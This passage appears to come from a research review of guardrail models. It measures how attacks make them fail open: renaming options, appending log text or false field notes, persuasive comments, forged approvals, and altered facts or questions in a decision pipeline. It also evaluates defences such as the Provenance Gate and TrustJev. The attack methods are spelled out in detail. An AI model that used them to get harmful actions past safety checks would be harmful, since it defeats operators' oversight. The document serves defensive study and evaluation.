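The next attack changed only the name of the permissive option, leaving the judged text and both definitions intact. On the four models that read option names, the most effective name raised the fail-open rate to between 93% and 100%. The table gives averages over the six policies. The third and fourth columns show what an attacker can expect after picking one or ten names at random from a list of 198, trying them, and keeping the best.

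| Model | Original name | One random name | Ten random names | Best of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-EN | 59.7% | 57.7% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| LAYA-ML | 82.0% | 33.1% | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| LAYA-TD | 60.0% | 59.1% | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7% | 23.6% | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| RLCD | 10.0% | No change | No change | No change |
| VON | 20.0% | No change | No change | No change |

The three LAYA models already allowed most prohibited actions with the original option names, so their final figures overstate the attack's effect. The Qwen result is more serious because Qwen was the best guardrail in the test, and one word made it allow every prohibited action under all six policies.

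A single random option name is a poor attack on the LAYA models and even makes LAYA-ML safer. An attacker therefore needs feedback, either from the target or from a similar model. The five names that worked best against LAYA-EN raised LAYA-TD's fail-open rate by 38 percentage points, as much as the five that worked best against LAYA-TD itself.

Filtering out suspicious option names would probably not help much. On policy 5, LAYA-TD failed open at an average rate of 57% with names of security actions, but still did so at 27% with unrelated nouns and 37% with neutral labels. Only synonyms of "block" had almost no effect.

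The attack is possible only if the program takes the names from a source the attacker can influence, such as a configuration file. But a developer could also choose a harmful name by accident, and nothing in the program's output would reveal it.

### One line of library code

Option names can't affect the decisions of VON and RLCD because the models never receive them. The software library around a typed decision model turns each option into text before the model reads it. LAYA's library writes the name, a colon and the definition. VON's library writes only the definition and uses the name afterwards to label the answer.

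Sun, Shi and colleagues reported in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (September 2026) that typed models follow an option's name over its definition. When they exchanged the definitions of "yes" and "no", the commercial model Jev switched to the other definition on 32.5% of 1,200 questions. When they named the options "0" and "1" instead, it switched on 2.1%, close to the 1.3% of answers that changed when they repeated an identical request.

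According to the companion study by Azizi and colleagues, Sun and colleagues attributed the effect to the decision head, the last part of the model, which turns its internal state into probabilities over the options. To test this, Azizi and colleagues changed only the line of code that writes out the options. With the names removed, all three LAYA models gave the same answers whatever the options were called. Adding the names to VON's input introduced the weakness, and its accuracy on three ordinary classification tasks fell from 85% to 23% when names contradicted definitions. The decision heads stayed the same throughout, which is strong evidence that the text these models receive causes the effect. Jev's code is not public, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment with it.

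Removing the names can lower accuracy when they are informative. LAYA-TD's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 80.7% on the ordinary tasks, but rose from 74.2% to 89.1% on a set of routing decisions where only the definition contained the rule. A guardrail that applies a company's own policy is more like the routing task, provided that its definitions are complete.

Users of a hosted model can check for the problem by asking the same question twice with different option names and comparing the probabilities. If the probabilities match, the names probably don't matter. Because Jev's answers vary slightly even between identical requests, a small difference on a single question would be weak evidence that the names matter.

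Training can also weaken the effect. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, moved each name to another option's definition in 951 synthetic questions. A version of Laya with ordinary additional training followed the name 59% of the time, compared with 11% for a version that had also trained on examples with shuffled names. A similar model still followed the name 27% of the time on kinds of question left out of training.

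Khan and colleagues then blocked the connections through which the retrained models access the definitions, and the share that followed the name returned to between 56% and 58%. The models had evidently learned to give the definitions more weight, but they still used the names. Nobody has tested whether an attacker could still find a name that works by searching through many.

### Refusals close to the threshold

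Added text can reverse a correct refusal easily because many refusals are narrow. In one GuardBench case, LAYA-TD gave "refuse" a probability of 0.58. With the six log lines it gave 0.48, and the action went ahead. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability of "refuse". The distance from the threshold, or margin, is

$$
m(x) = \left| s(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|
$$

and here it was only 0.08. LAYA-TD correctly refused 338 messages in the three public datasets, with a median probability of 0.57 and a maximum of 0.82. The email with a score of 0.91 in the opening illustration would have been an unusually confident case. On jailbreak messages, attacks reversed 55% of the refusals closest to the threshold and none of those furthest from it.

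Lowering the threshold makes more scores count as refusals, but LAYA-TD's scores are too close together for this to work well. On policy 5, moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 reduced the fail-open rate under attack from 68.7% to 10.0%, but raised the fail-closed rate without an attack from 26.0% to 70.7%. At 0.30, the guardrail refused everything.

### Escalating the least confident cases

Sending narrow verdicts to a person fails as a remedy, even if those are the verdicts that attacks reverse, because the guardrail receives only the attacked text. Over 1,410 verdicts that attacks reversed in the public datasets, the margin was 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 after it. In 53% of cases, the wrong verdict had a wider margin than the correct one it replaced. The example that fell from 0.58 to 0.48 would look uncertain to a reviewer, but it is not typical.

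Azizi and colleagues set an escalation rule that would send 10% of ordinary traffic to a reviewer. Under attack, it lowered the fail-open rate only from 60% to 54%. A rule that sent 46% of attacked traffic for review still let through a quarter of the prohibited messages.

Low confidence is a better warning when nobody is attacking. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) rewrote tables without changing their content, for example by reordering columns. Jev's classification changed under at least one rewrite for 34% of table rows, but for only 0.9% of the quarter of rows it had been most confident about. The paper measured confidence on the original tables, but a guardrail under attack has no unaltered input on which to measure it.

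Misleading option names can make a model more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. In the companion study, LAYA-TD's confidence was normally higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time. When the names contradicted the definitions, this fell to 24%. An operator who escalated the least confident cases would then have sent mostly correct answers for review and accepted the wrong ones.

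Some models also return a number called "confidence" that is easy to misread. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found that four open models compute it from the probabilities *p*ₖ of the *K* options as

$$
c = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k
$$

A fifth model, Clef-27B, uses a different formula. For two options with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09, the first formula gives about 0.56 and Clef's gives 0.82. Neither number is the probability that the verdict is correct. An escalation rule set for one model would behave differently on another. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which calls typed decision models "System One models", concludes from six datasets that operators need to validate thresholds on their own task.

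### Five defences

Any guardrail is harder to get past if it refuses more often. To test whether a defence did more than increase refusals, Azizi and colleagues compared it with the undefended model, whose threshold they set so that it refused as many permitted actions as the defended model. They counted the defence as better only if fewer attacks succeeded against it. They made this comparison for four defences, each on three models and six policies, and tested the fifth separately.

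| Defence | Better / equal / worse | What still got through |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only the fields that the policy mentions | 16 / 2 / 0 | False notes inside those fields |
| Average the results under three sets of neutral names | 10 / 6 / 2 | Misleading text |
| Ask under two sets of names and refuse if the verdicts differ | 10 / 6 / 2 | Text chosen to sway both verdicts |
| Call the options A and B | 9 / 7 / 2 | Misleading text |
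| Tell the model to ignore the names | Not compared | Other names |

Renaming the options A and B stops an attacker who controls only the names, because the program overwrites whatever name it receives. Averaging over several sets of neutral names also stops this attacker. With either defense, the judged text still reaches the model. On jailbreak messages, the simple renaming raised LAYA-TD's accuracy from 68% to 86% and cut the fail-open rate under attack from 63.2% to 3.5%. The defended guardrail still allowed 68.0% of the attacked messages it should have refused on prompt injections, and 84.6% on toxic requests.

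Comparing two verdicts works only when the attacker targets just one of them. When the researchers searched for text that turned both verdicts into "allow", the average fail-open rate against LAYA-TD rose from 52.5% to 71.6%.

Telling the model to judge by the definitions alone made almost no difference to the LAYA models. On the larger Qwen model, it stopped the name that had worked best, but a new search through the same 198 names found another that again reached 100% on all six policies. The instruction did make the search harder, since the expected fail-open rate after ten random tries was 41%, compared with 88% without it.

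Passing only the relevant fields was the strongest defence. It removes the tool output where the attacker had been writing, and no attack of the original kind succeeded against it. An attacker who knows about the defence can write in the remaining fields, for example by adding a note that an outside address is an approved copy of an internal one. Such notes reached a fail-open rate of 100% on at least one policy for four of the five typed models, and 56% for LAYA-ML. They failed on policy 5, where the definition of "allow" contains no surface detail that an attacker can imitate in a field, but on that policy the defence also refused 68.7% of permitted actions.

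### A plain rule over parsed fields

The false notes work because the model receives each field as free text. Azizi and colleagues therefore had a program parse each field and pass on only its value, so that a destination field could contain only an address. The success rate of the false notes, which had averaged 20% to 66% depending on the model, fell to zero on every policy.

Misleading values were harder to stop. An outside address can contain the company's domain name as part of a longer name, and parsing leaves it intact because the address is valid. Average fail-open rates with values like this were still between 20% and 50%.

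The researchers then replaced the model with a few lines of code that applied each policy directly to the parsed values. The code was right on 100% of the actions, and neither attack affected it. This was possible because GuardBench is designed so that every action contains exactly the attributes that determine the answer. Nobody can parse a jailbreak message or a toxic request into such fields, so for those tasks neither this replacement nor the defence is available.

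### Larger models on 250 messages

Delaunay's audit of November 2026 is much more informative about typed decision models. It tested five open models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters on 125 attacks and 125 harmless messages. The attacks came from the online game Tensor Trust and were attempts to extract a secret or override a model's instructions. Fifty of the harmless messages were legitimate technical questions containing words such as "password" or "ignore". The fail-open rates in the table are calculated from the published shares of attacks caught at a threshold of 0.5.

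| Model | Parameters | Fail-open rate | Fail-closed rate | Attack ranked above harmless message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 90.4% | 0.8% | 93.3% |
| Tev1-4B | 4 billion | 29.6% | 0% | 99.6% |
| Nimble-9B | 9 billion | 30.4% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 9 billion | 20.0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| Clef-27B | 27 billion | 4.8% | 0% | 99.8% |

The last column shows the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless message. It is close to 100% for every model with at least 4 billion parameters, so most of their errors come from the threshold. Tev1-4B misses almost 30% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5, and a lower threshold should catch many of them with few false alarms. Lowering LAYA-TD's threshold on GuardBench did not give a similarly good tradeoff.

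The two studies differ most obviously in model size. Even the smallest model in the audit has almost twice as many parameters as the largest typed model on GuardBench, and it was the only one in the audit that missed most attacks. The LAYA family may also be a weak example of its kind. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, gave two LAYA models workflow decisions with neutral option names. The models got 35% and 37% right, below the 47% achievable without reading the input. Jev got 73%, and Kev-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, got 71%.

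But size cannot explain the whole gap. The larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, had a fail-open rate of 80.7% on the prompt injections that Azizi and colleagues used. In the audit, an ordinary Gemma model with 8 billion parameters had a rate of 36.8%. Both had zero false alarms and gave their answer without writing any text. The audit's messages may be easier, or Gemma, the newer model, may be better. No model appears in both studies, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

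The attackers differ even more. The players of Tensor Trust were trying to fool the model in the game, and Delaunay added nothing to their messages to get them past the guardrail. The audit therefore measures how well the models recognize ordinary attacks, without added log text, polite closings or new option names. Azizi and colleagues chose additions that might change a verdict, but they drew them from fixed lists and did not optimize them, so a more determined attacker could probably do better.

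The audit found one other way for the question to influence the verdict. When a program asks two questions about the same text in one request, the model reads the first question before answering the second. This changed 17% of Clef-27B's yes-or-no answers on general tasks, but at most 4% of any typed model's answers on the injection messages. A program can avoid the effect by sending the guardrail's question in a separate request.

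Evidence is mixed on whether larger typed models resist misleading names. When Rafe and Das swapped the names "yes" and "no", Jev and the Laya models changed many answers, but four open models with roughly 2 billion to 9 billion parameters changed only 4.2% to 6.5% of theirs. When Zhang and colleagues renamed or reordered the options in their study of tables, Jev, Clef and Kev-27B changed 2% to 8% of their row classifications. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions changed 8% to 17% when the options were renamed.

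These tests used a few names chosen in advance, but an attacker can try many and keep the most harmful one. For the larger Qwen model, the fail-open rate averaged 24% after one random name and 100% after a full search. Nobody has run such a search, or the log text attack on GuardBench, against a typed model the size of Clef-27B.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. There were no false alarms among 125 harmless messages, but the upper end of Delaunay's 95% confidence interval is 2.9%. At that rate, a service that handles 100,000 harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 2,900 of them.

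## Outside comments that add no facts, and the Provenance Gate

Injected instructions seemed at first to have little effect on Jev. In September, Wu and Lim tested Jev on 510 decisions rebuilt from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents (*Decision Hijacking*, 2026). In each case, an agent had just received a tool's reply containing a planted instruction. Jev had to choose the agent's next step from three options: finish the user's task, repeat the last tool call, or call the tool the attacker wanted. It chose the attacker's tool in nine cases, or 1.8%.

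Adding a phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions reduced this to zero, although the same phrase strengthens attacks on some chat models. When the attacker could see Jev's probabilities and revise the planted text, the success rate rose only to 3.5%, or 18 of the 510 cases. The attack succeeded in all 13 cases where Jev initially had at most a slight preference for the safe options, but in only five of the other 497.

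The 1.8% depends heavily on the attack text, which InjecAgent's designers wrote for chat models. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a different set of decisions and tailored the attack text to each question. Their injected commands reversed 92.0% of Jev's correct decisions. An invalid argument for a wrong answer, containing no command, reversed 77.2%. When they repeated requests without changing them, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong.

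### A changed decision may be correct

Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, argue that the 1.8% also understates the danger because outsiders can persuade a model without giving it orders. Applications often append other people's text to a case, such as customers' replies to a support ticket. In November, Wang and colleagues tested whether comments that give no orders, add no facts and claim no authority can still change a decision.

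Earlier attacks changed the information given to the model. Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026), in *Jev as a judge*, placed counterfeit policies in the input and got past a check on risky tool calls in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *JevOut*, inserted natural-looking background sentences, which switched 61.4% of Jev's 508 correct decisions to a wrong option they had chosen in advance. An operator could in principle remove a counterfeit policy, or check a new fact against a trusted source.

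New facts also make the results hard to interpret, because a changed decision shows that the comment had influence, but not that it caused an error. Suppose a guardrail refuses to send customer records to an outside firm, and someone then comments that the customers have consented. If the comment is true and the policy permits sharing with consent, "allow" is the correct verdict.

To address this problem, Hu and colleagues had language models review the altered requests, and discarded 28% of them. The review had the largest effect on attacks that added options resembling the correct one. Their success rate fell from 38.4% to 8.3%, mainly because many of the added options were also correct.

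Wang and colleagues avoid judging the new answer at all. They treat a decision as the result of applying a rule *R* to the facts *F*. The question supplies the rule, which consists of the options and the criterion for choosing among them. The facts come from the record of the case and from sources with authority to change it. The correct decision is then

$$
D^{*} = R(F)
$$

They define a change of decision as legitimate if and only if it can be attributed to an authorized change of fact, and any other change as manipulation. The definition depends on the source of a change, not on whether the comment behind it is true. The comment about consent would count as manipulation even if the customers had consented, unless its writer had authority to add facts to the case.

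A manipulation in this sense does not always produce a wrong decision, but it does if the model was right beforehand and the comments add no facts. The facts *F* stay the same, and so does the rule *R*, because a commenter cannot edit the question. The correct decision *D*\* therefore stays the same too. Since the model had already reached *D*\*, we know that any different decision is wrong without having to examine it.

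The argument assumes that the rule and the facts determine a single correct answer. But many questions leave their criterion partly open, and a comment may propose a reading that some people would accept. Wang and colleagues concede that readers may regard this as changing the question. In a smaller test on 58 decisions, excluding such comments reduced the attack's successes from 20 to 15, so the attack can work without them.

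Human judgement gives the argument little support. Two annotators judged whether the added text would change the correct decision, and their agreement was close to chance. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.08, and 0.14 after they received clearer instructions. The claim that every reversal is an error therefore depends mostly on the definition.

### Reversing a third of Jev's correct decisions

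The attacker in this study could append up to ten comments of at most 400 characters each. The application labelled every comment as external. The attacker knew the correct decision and could see Jev's probabilities, but could not alter the record, the question or the labels.

One test item is a film review containing the phrase "best enjoyed by frat boys". Jev gave it 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 4, which counted as a correct negative rating. Jev's score for the same review rose to 2.01, which is neutral, after two comments described the phrase as praise.

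Wang and colleagues counted a reversal only if the answer passed the decision boundary by at least a tenth of the scale. For the review, the correct range ended at 1.5, so the score had to reach 1.9. The last column of the table counts only successes in which a separate language model, not used in the attack, found no new fact or other violation.

| Task | Correct decisions attacked | Reversed | Reversed and passed the check |
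|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 91 | 20 (22.0%) | 16 (17.6%) |
| Choices based on a long story | 67 | 44 (65.7%) | 40 (59.7%) |
| Ratings of film reviews | 58 | 11 (19.0%) | 9 (15.5%) |
| All | 216 | 75 (34.7%) | 65 (30.1%) |

The researchers sent each of the 75 successful inputs to Jev five more times, and 72 produced a wrong decision every time. The comments came from a model with only 12 billion parameters, so a more capable attacker would probably do better. On a subset of 59 decisions, a stronger writer raised the share of reversals that passed the check from 34% to 58%.

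The attack reversed 47% to 67% of the correct decisions made by five open models, compared with 15% to 31% of Jev's on the same items. The 9-billion-parameter version of Kev did hardly better than the 4-billion one, with 47% of its correct decisions reversed rather than 48%.

### Checking that the comments added no facts

While preparing the attack, the researchers used a language model to reject any comment that added a fact about the case that the record did not state or strictly imply. The model also rejected comments that contradicted the record, altered the question, dictated an answer or claimed authority. The researchers did not tell the model the correct decision or how well a comment had worked, so it had no basis for favouring effective comments.

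To test the checks, the researchers prepared 30 comments, 20 of which broke a rule. Both the first model and the separate model used afterwards caught all 20. The first also rejected three of the ten acceptable comments, which suggests that it was too strict.

Two graduate students then examined 30 random successes without knowing which attack had produced them. They never both found a new fact in the same success, and their agreement on this question was good (kappa = 0.78). When a violation reported by either student disqualified a success, 27 of the 30 remained valid. This is fairly strong evidence that the comments added no facts, even though the students could not agree on the correct decision.

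JevOut did much worse on the same checks. Wang and colleagues ran its code on 221 of Jev's correct decisions and reversed 125, but 99 of the successful attacks contained new facts. Only 24 passed every check, or 10.9% of the decisions attacked. Wang and colleagues compare this with 30.1% for their own attack, which they therefore claim is 2.8 times as effective.

The comparison applies a rule against new facts, but Xu, Song and colleagues designed JevOut to allow a relevant new fact as long as the correct answer stays the same. Their annotators judged that 91.6% of 250 successful additions were natural, preserved the answer and contained no decisive new evidence. JevOut is therefore good evidence that extra context can mislead Jev, but it cannot show how effective persuasion is without new facts.

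### Broad judgements and clear rules

Jev was most vulnerable on the long stories, where no single sentence settles the answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, found a similar pattern in security tasks. They added forged approvals to the input that appeared to come from another moderation service. None of these got a harmful request past Jev when it was checking for listed kinds of harm. On phishing, where a judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together, forged approvals made Jev pass 19% to 29% of the emails it had flagged. Unlike the comments in the November study, these approvals claimed authority.

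Wang and colleagues suggest that a typed answer compresses a judgement, and that a comment can supply the criterion for that judgement because the question does not fully specify one. A policy against sending "sensitive" files would leave more room for this than a policy against sending files from a named folder to addresses outside the company.

None of their three tasks is a guardrail decision, but Hu and colleagues tested one. Agentgateway, an open-source program that sits between users and language models, can use Jev to score each message for jailbreaks from 0 to 3, and it blocks messages that score 2 or more. A known jailbreak message scored 2.5. When Hu and colleagues added an argument that the request concerned only the format of the answer, the message scored below 1.9 in all three trials, and the gateway let it through.

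### The Provenance Gate, step by step

Wang and colleagues also propose a defence, the Provenance Gate, which relies on the application knowing who wrote each piece of text rather than on recognizing misleading comments. Let *s*₀ be the original record, *A* the entries from authorized sources and *U* the entries from everybody else. The application already has two decisions from the model, *d*ᵦ based on *s*₀ alone and *d*ₙ based on *s*₀, *A* and *U* together. The gate works as follows.

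1. It removes *U* and has the model decide again from *s*₀ and *A*. The result is the trusted decision, *d*ₜ. If there are no authorized entries, *d*ₜ equals *d*ᵦ and this step needs no new query.
2. In the same query, it includes a second question about whether any authorized entry changes or reinterprets the rule instead of only reporting facts.
3. If *d*ₜ differs from *d*ᵦ, it accepts the change only if the model gives at least a 50% probability that the rule is unchanged. Otherwise it escalates the case to a person.
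4. It also escalates if the trusted answer lies exactly on a boundary between two decisions.
5. In all other cases it returns *d*ₜ. If *d*ₙ is different, the outside text caused the difference, so the gate holds that change back and reports it.

Suppose a policy allows customer records to go to an outside firm only if the firm has a valid data agreement. The legal department is authorized to add facts, but the firm is not. The table gives four possible cases.

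| What arrives | *d*ᵦ | *d*ₙ | *d*ₜ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm argues that an unsigned draft is as good as an agreement | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse, and report the held change |
| The legal department records a signed agreement | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The legal department records that the agreement has expired, and the firm argues that it still counts | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse, and report the held change |
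| The legal department writes that the policy should not apply to small firms | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Escalate |

The third case shows why the gate always obtains the trusted decision when there are authorized entries. To save model calls, the gate could query the model again only if *d*ₙ differed from *d*ᵦ. But here both are "allow", because the firm's argument has cancelled the effect of the expired agreement, so the gate would send the records.

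The fourth step applies to the film review. Its score without comments is 0.50, exactly halfway between two ratings, so the gate sends it to a person, and the rise to 2.01 does not affect that decision.

### Why outside text cannot change the result

The central proposition is that the gate's output depends only on the record, the authorized entries and the question. Let *a*ₜ be the model's full answer without the outside text, from which the application reads *d*ₜ, and let *p* be the probability that the rule is unchanged. Then

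$$
\text{output} =
\begin{cases}
\text{escalate} & \text{if } a_t \text{ lies on a boundary} \\
\text{escalate} & \text{if } d_t \neq d_b \text{ and } p < 0.5 \\
d_t & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The model produces *d*ᵦ from the record alone, and *a*ₜ and *p* from the record and the authorized entries. None of these values depends on *U*, so if an attacker replaces *U* with any other text, the values and the output stay the same. The decision *d*ₙ depends on *U*, but the gate uses it only to decide whether to report a held change. Better wording therefore doesn't help an attacker, even one who knows exactly how the gate works.

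The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the model gives identical answers to identical inputs, which Jev does only approximately. In the comment study, repeating a query without any comments turned 1.4% of correct decisions into wrong ones, or 4.4% on the long stories. An attacker can't use this random variation to choose the result, but if each comment triggers a new query, someone who keeps posting comments could get several chances at a favorable one. Storing the trusted answer until the record or an authorized entry changes should prevent this.

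The other assumption is that only the application assigns roles to text, and does so correctly. JevOut's sentences violate this assumption because they are inside the record without a label. False entries that an attacker made through an authorized employee's account would also violate it. The gate would treat both as trusted.

The gate enforces the stronger form of data-flow integrity described earlier, but only where the model can reach a decision without the untrusted text.

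### Four defences in the prompt

Wang and colleagues compared the gate with four prompt defences, which leave the comments in the input and try to reduce their influence. They first replayed the 75 successful attacks on Jev against each defence. They then let the attacker adapt to each prompt defence on a subset of about 60 decisions.

| Defence | What it does | Replayed attacks blocked | Fall in successes after the attacker adapted |
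|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tells the model that comments are unverified opinions | 41 of 75 (55%) | 30% |
| Delimiting | Encloses the comments in special marks | 43 of 75 (57%) | 30% |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space in the comments with a marker | 37 of 75 (49%) | 24% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the task after the comments | 31 of 75 (41%) | 38% |
| Provenance Gate | Decides without the comments | 75 of 75 (100%) | Not tested |

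The prompt defences were less reliable on the open models, where no defence blocked more than 52% of the attacks. The instruction blocked only 2 of 57 attacks on a model called Strands. Datamarking worked best on three of the five models and worst on another, so an operator would have to test each defence on the model in use.

Escalating low-confidence answers to a person blocked 64% of the replayed attacks on Jev, but it also escalated 26% of the correct decisions that nobody had attacked. Hu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a service that acted only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. Under attack, 23.5% of the answers it acted on were wrong.

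The gate's perfect score adds little to the proof. The replayed cases contained no authorized entries, so the gate returned the decision Jev had made before the comments arrived, and the study included only cases where that decision was right. The gate escalated one case and held the change in the other 74.

A smaller test is more informative because it included authorized changes that the gate should accept. It used 18 records whose correct answers followed from an exact rule. Without the gate, Jev followed 11.9% of the unauthorized entries, some of which asserted facts. With the gate, it followed none, and the gate accepted all the authorized changes. With the smallest Kev model (0.8 billion parameters), the gate wrongly held or escalated 45.5% of the authorized changes because the model often mistook a new fact for a new rule. Outside text still had no effect on the model's output.

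The gate needs at most one query beyond those the application already makes. An operator who doesn't need reports of attempted manipulation could skip the query that includes the outside text, since its answer never affects the output.

### What the gate leaves out

The gate protects the model's trusted decision even if it is wrong. Before any comments, Jev answered 220 of the 300 test items correctly, and the gate would preserve its mistakes on the other 80. In the test with exact rules, the 9-billion-parameter Kev followed none of the unauthorized entries even without the gate, but its accuracy with the gate was only 75%.

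The gate also cannot use true information from outsiders. If a customer writes that somebody has stolen their account, the gate will hold back any change this makes to the guardrail's decision, and a payment that the guardrail had approved will go ahead. Wang and colleagues recommend sending such comments to an authorized reviewer, who can enter the fact into the case. That takes time, and somebody has to decide which comments deserve a review.

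Many guardrails judge text that comes entirely from the person under suspicion, such as a jailbreak message or a phishing email. If the gate removed that outside text, nothing would remain to judge. The gate could not have helped Agentgateway, because the misleading argument was part of the user's message.

Decisions about an agent's actions are a better fit. In the opening illustration, the application could treat the proposed email and the company's policy as the record, and label the supplier's web page as unauthorized text. The guardrail would then judge the email without the line that looked like a prior approval. This works only if the label stays with the text. If the agent repeated the supposed approval in its description of the email, the claim would enter the record as trusted, much as planted text lost its label between CaMeL agents.

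### TrustJev: limiting the influence of evidence

Some decisions are impossible without facts from outsiders. *TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves fee refunds of up to $5 and sends larger requests to a person. The amount appears only in the customer's email. A request for $3 should be approved and one for $10 should not, while a $200 request should go to a person even if the email contains an instruction to approve it. The Provenance Gate would remove the email, including the amount needed for the decision.

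TrustJev, the model they built for such cases, separates the policy from the evidence inside the model. It gives each option *k* a policy score *a*ₖ, which it computes without access to the evidence. It then adds a correction *r*ₖ based on the evidence:

$$
z_k = a_k + r_k \qquad |r_k| \le \beta
$$

The option with the highest total *z*ₖ normally wins. The limit *β* depends only on the policy and the options, so nothing in the email can raise it.

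Let *m* be the lead of the policy's preferred option over its closest rival. At worst, the evidence lowers the preferred option by *β* and raises the rival by *β*, which reduces the lead by 2*β*. The preferred option is therefore certain to win if

$$
m > 2\beta
$$

Suppose the policy score is 3 for "refuse" and 0 for "allow". If *β* is 1, the evidence can move the scores no further than 2 and 1, so "refuse" still wins. If *β* is 2, it can move them to 1 and 2, and "allow" wins.

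Xu, Liu and colleagues trained the model to have a clear preference when the policy alone settles the decision, and hardly any when the decision depends on facts. In their tests, the guarantee covered 100% of decisions settled by policy alone and 0% of those that depended on facts. For a request like the $3 refund, TrustJev therefore relies on how the model has learned to tell facts from instructions, with no proof that an attacker cannot mislead the model.

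That training worked well against the attacks in the study. The researchers tried 32 fixed attacks on each case in a set of authorization decisions. TrustJev answered all 32 correctly in 95.77% of cases, compared with 80.98% for the best competing model. It did less well on password checks from the game Tensor Trust, answering 89.27% of the attacked inputs correctly.

These results do not show how TrustJev would handle the comments that changed Jev's decisions. The attacks inserted instructions, false claims of authority and fake verification results, and did not adapt to the model's answers. The limit on evidence also does not distinguish true facts from false ones, so a customer who lies about a fact the policy depends on can still change the outcome. TrustJev requires training a model with this structure, which a company that rents Jev cannot do, whereas the Provenance Gate works with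 any hosted model.

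## Authentic answers applied to the wrong decision

The Provenance Gate keeps outside text from changing a model's answer. But even a correct answer can lead to the wrong action if the program gives the model false facts, asks it the wrong question or applies its answer to another case. DICE, an October 2026 study by Dong and colleagues, examined these errors in an application built around Jev.

They describe the application as a chain of functions:

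$$
s = E(x) \qquad q = Q(s,\pi) \qquad r \sim J(\cdot \mid s,q) \qquad e = I(s,q,r) \qquad y = F(e,\pi)
$$

The first component, *E*, extracts the facts *s* from a source record *x*. The second, *Q*, uses these facts and the policy π to write a question *q*. Jev (*J*) returns the response *r*. The third component, *I*, interprets the response as evidence *e*, and fixed code *F* turns the evidence into the decision *y*. The attacker can replace the output of one of the three language model components, *E*, *Q* or *I*, but cannot change the record, the policy, Jev or the fixed code.

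Let *y*\*(*x*, π) be the correct decision, and let *C*(*s*, *q*, *r*) be 1 if *r* correctly answers question *q* about the facts *s*. Primes mark the values in the attacked run, and *y*ₜ is the decision the attacker wants. An attack succeeds if

$$
y = y^{*}(x,\pi) \qquad y' = y_t \neq y^{*}(x,\pi) \qquad C(s,q,r) = C(s',q',r') = 1
$$

The last condition excludes Jev's ordinary mistakes. It can hold even when the decision is wrong, because *C* compares the response with the facts and question that Jev received, not with the original record.

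### One credential, three alterations

The study's main example is an operator whose credential no longer permits the use of a machine. Suppose (the dates are invented) that the company has updated its record to show that the credential expired on 3 March, and the operator asks to use the machine on 5 March. The correct decision is to refuse, but each row of the table leads to approval.

| Altered component | What Jev receives | Jev's correct answer | What the program does |
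|---|---|---|---|
| Fact extraction | An expiry date of 6 March, and the question whether to grant permission | Yes | Approves |
| Question writing | The true expiry date, and the question whether to withhold permission | Yes | Reads "yes" as approval |
| Interpretation | The true expiry date, and the question whether to grant permission | No | Uses a "yes" from before the update |

To test false facts, Dong and colleagues wrote 12 eligibility records and chose six refusals as targets. They could make up to five attempts per target and move the expiry date by at most five days. All six refusals became approvals. Because they could try repeatedly, this result does not show how often a single arbitrary change would succeed.

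The reversed question produced 11 wrong approvals in 12 cases. In the remaining case, Jev answered the reversed question incorrectly, presumably with "no". The fixed code treats "no" as a refusal, so the two errors would have cancelled out. When the researchers repeated the 12 requests in five further rounds, the rate of wrong approvals averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. These figures are consistent with 11 wrong approvals in three rounds and 12 in the other two. The variation came from one answer near the threshold.

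Reusing an old approval worked in all 12 cases. Jev had correctly answered both the earlier request and the current one, but the altered component passed on the earlier answer.

In a follow-up, the researchers applied each alteration separately to 36 actions under six kinds of rule. Each alteration led to the wrong decision for all 36 actions. However, the researchers had chosen actions for which such a change could reverse the decision, and an AI model, not a person, had reviewed the correct answers.

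These small synthetic tests do not estimate how often the errors happen, and they alter only one component at a time. Dong and colleagues mention injecting text into a document as one way an attacker might influence a component, but did not test it. A language model that extracts facts or writes questions could make the same errors without an attacker.

### Checking the links

Dong and colleagues tested checks for each alteration. The third column shows how many wrong decisions passed the check, and the last shows how many legitimate inputs it accepted.

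| Alteration | Check | Wrong decisions passed | Legitimate inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Fixed question, but no comparison with the source | 6 of 6 | Not measured |
| False facts | Comparison with the source record | 0 of 6 | 33 of 36 |
| Reversed question | Does the question express the same policy? | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Reversed question | Does "yes" mean approval? | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
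| Old approval | Are the response's bytes authentic? | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Old approval | Auditor sees only the selected exchange | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Old approval | Does the answer match the current request? | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Old approval | Auditor sees the full record of the run | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

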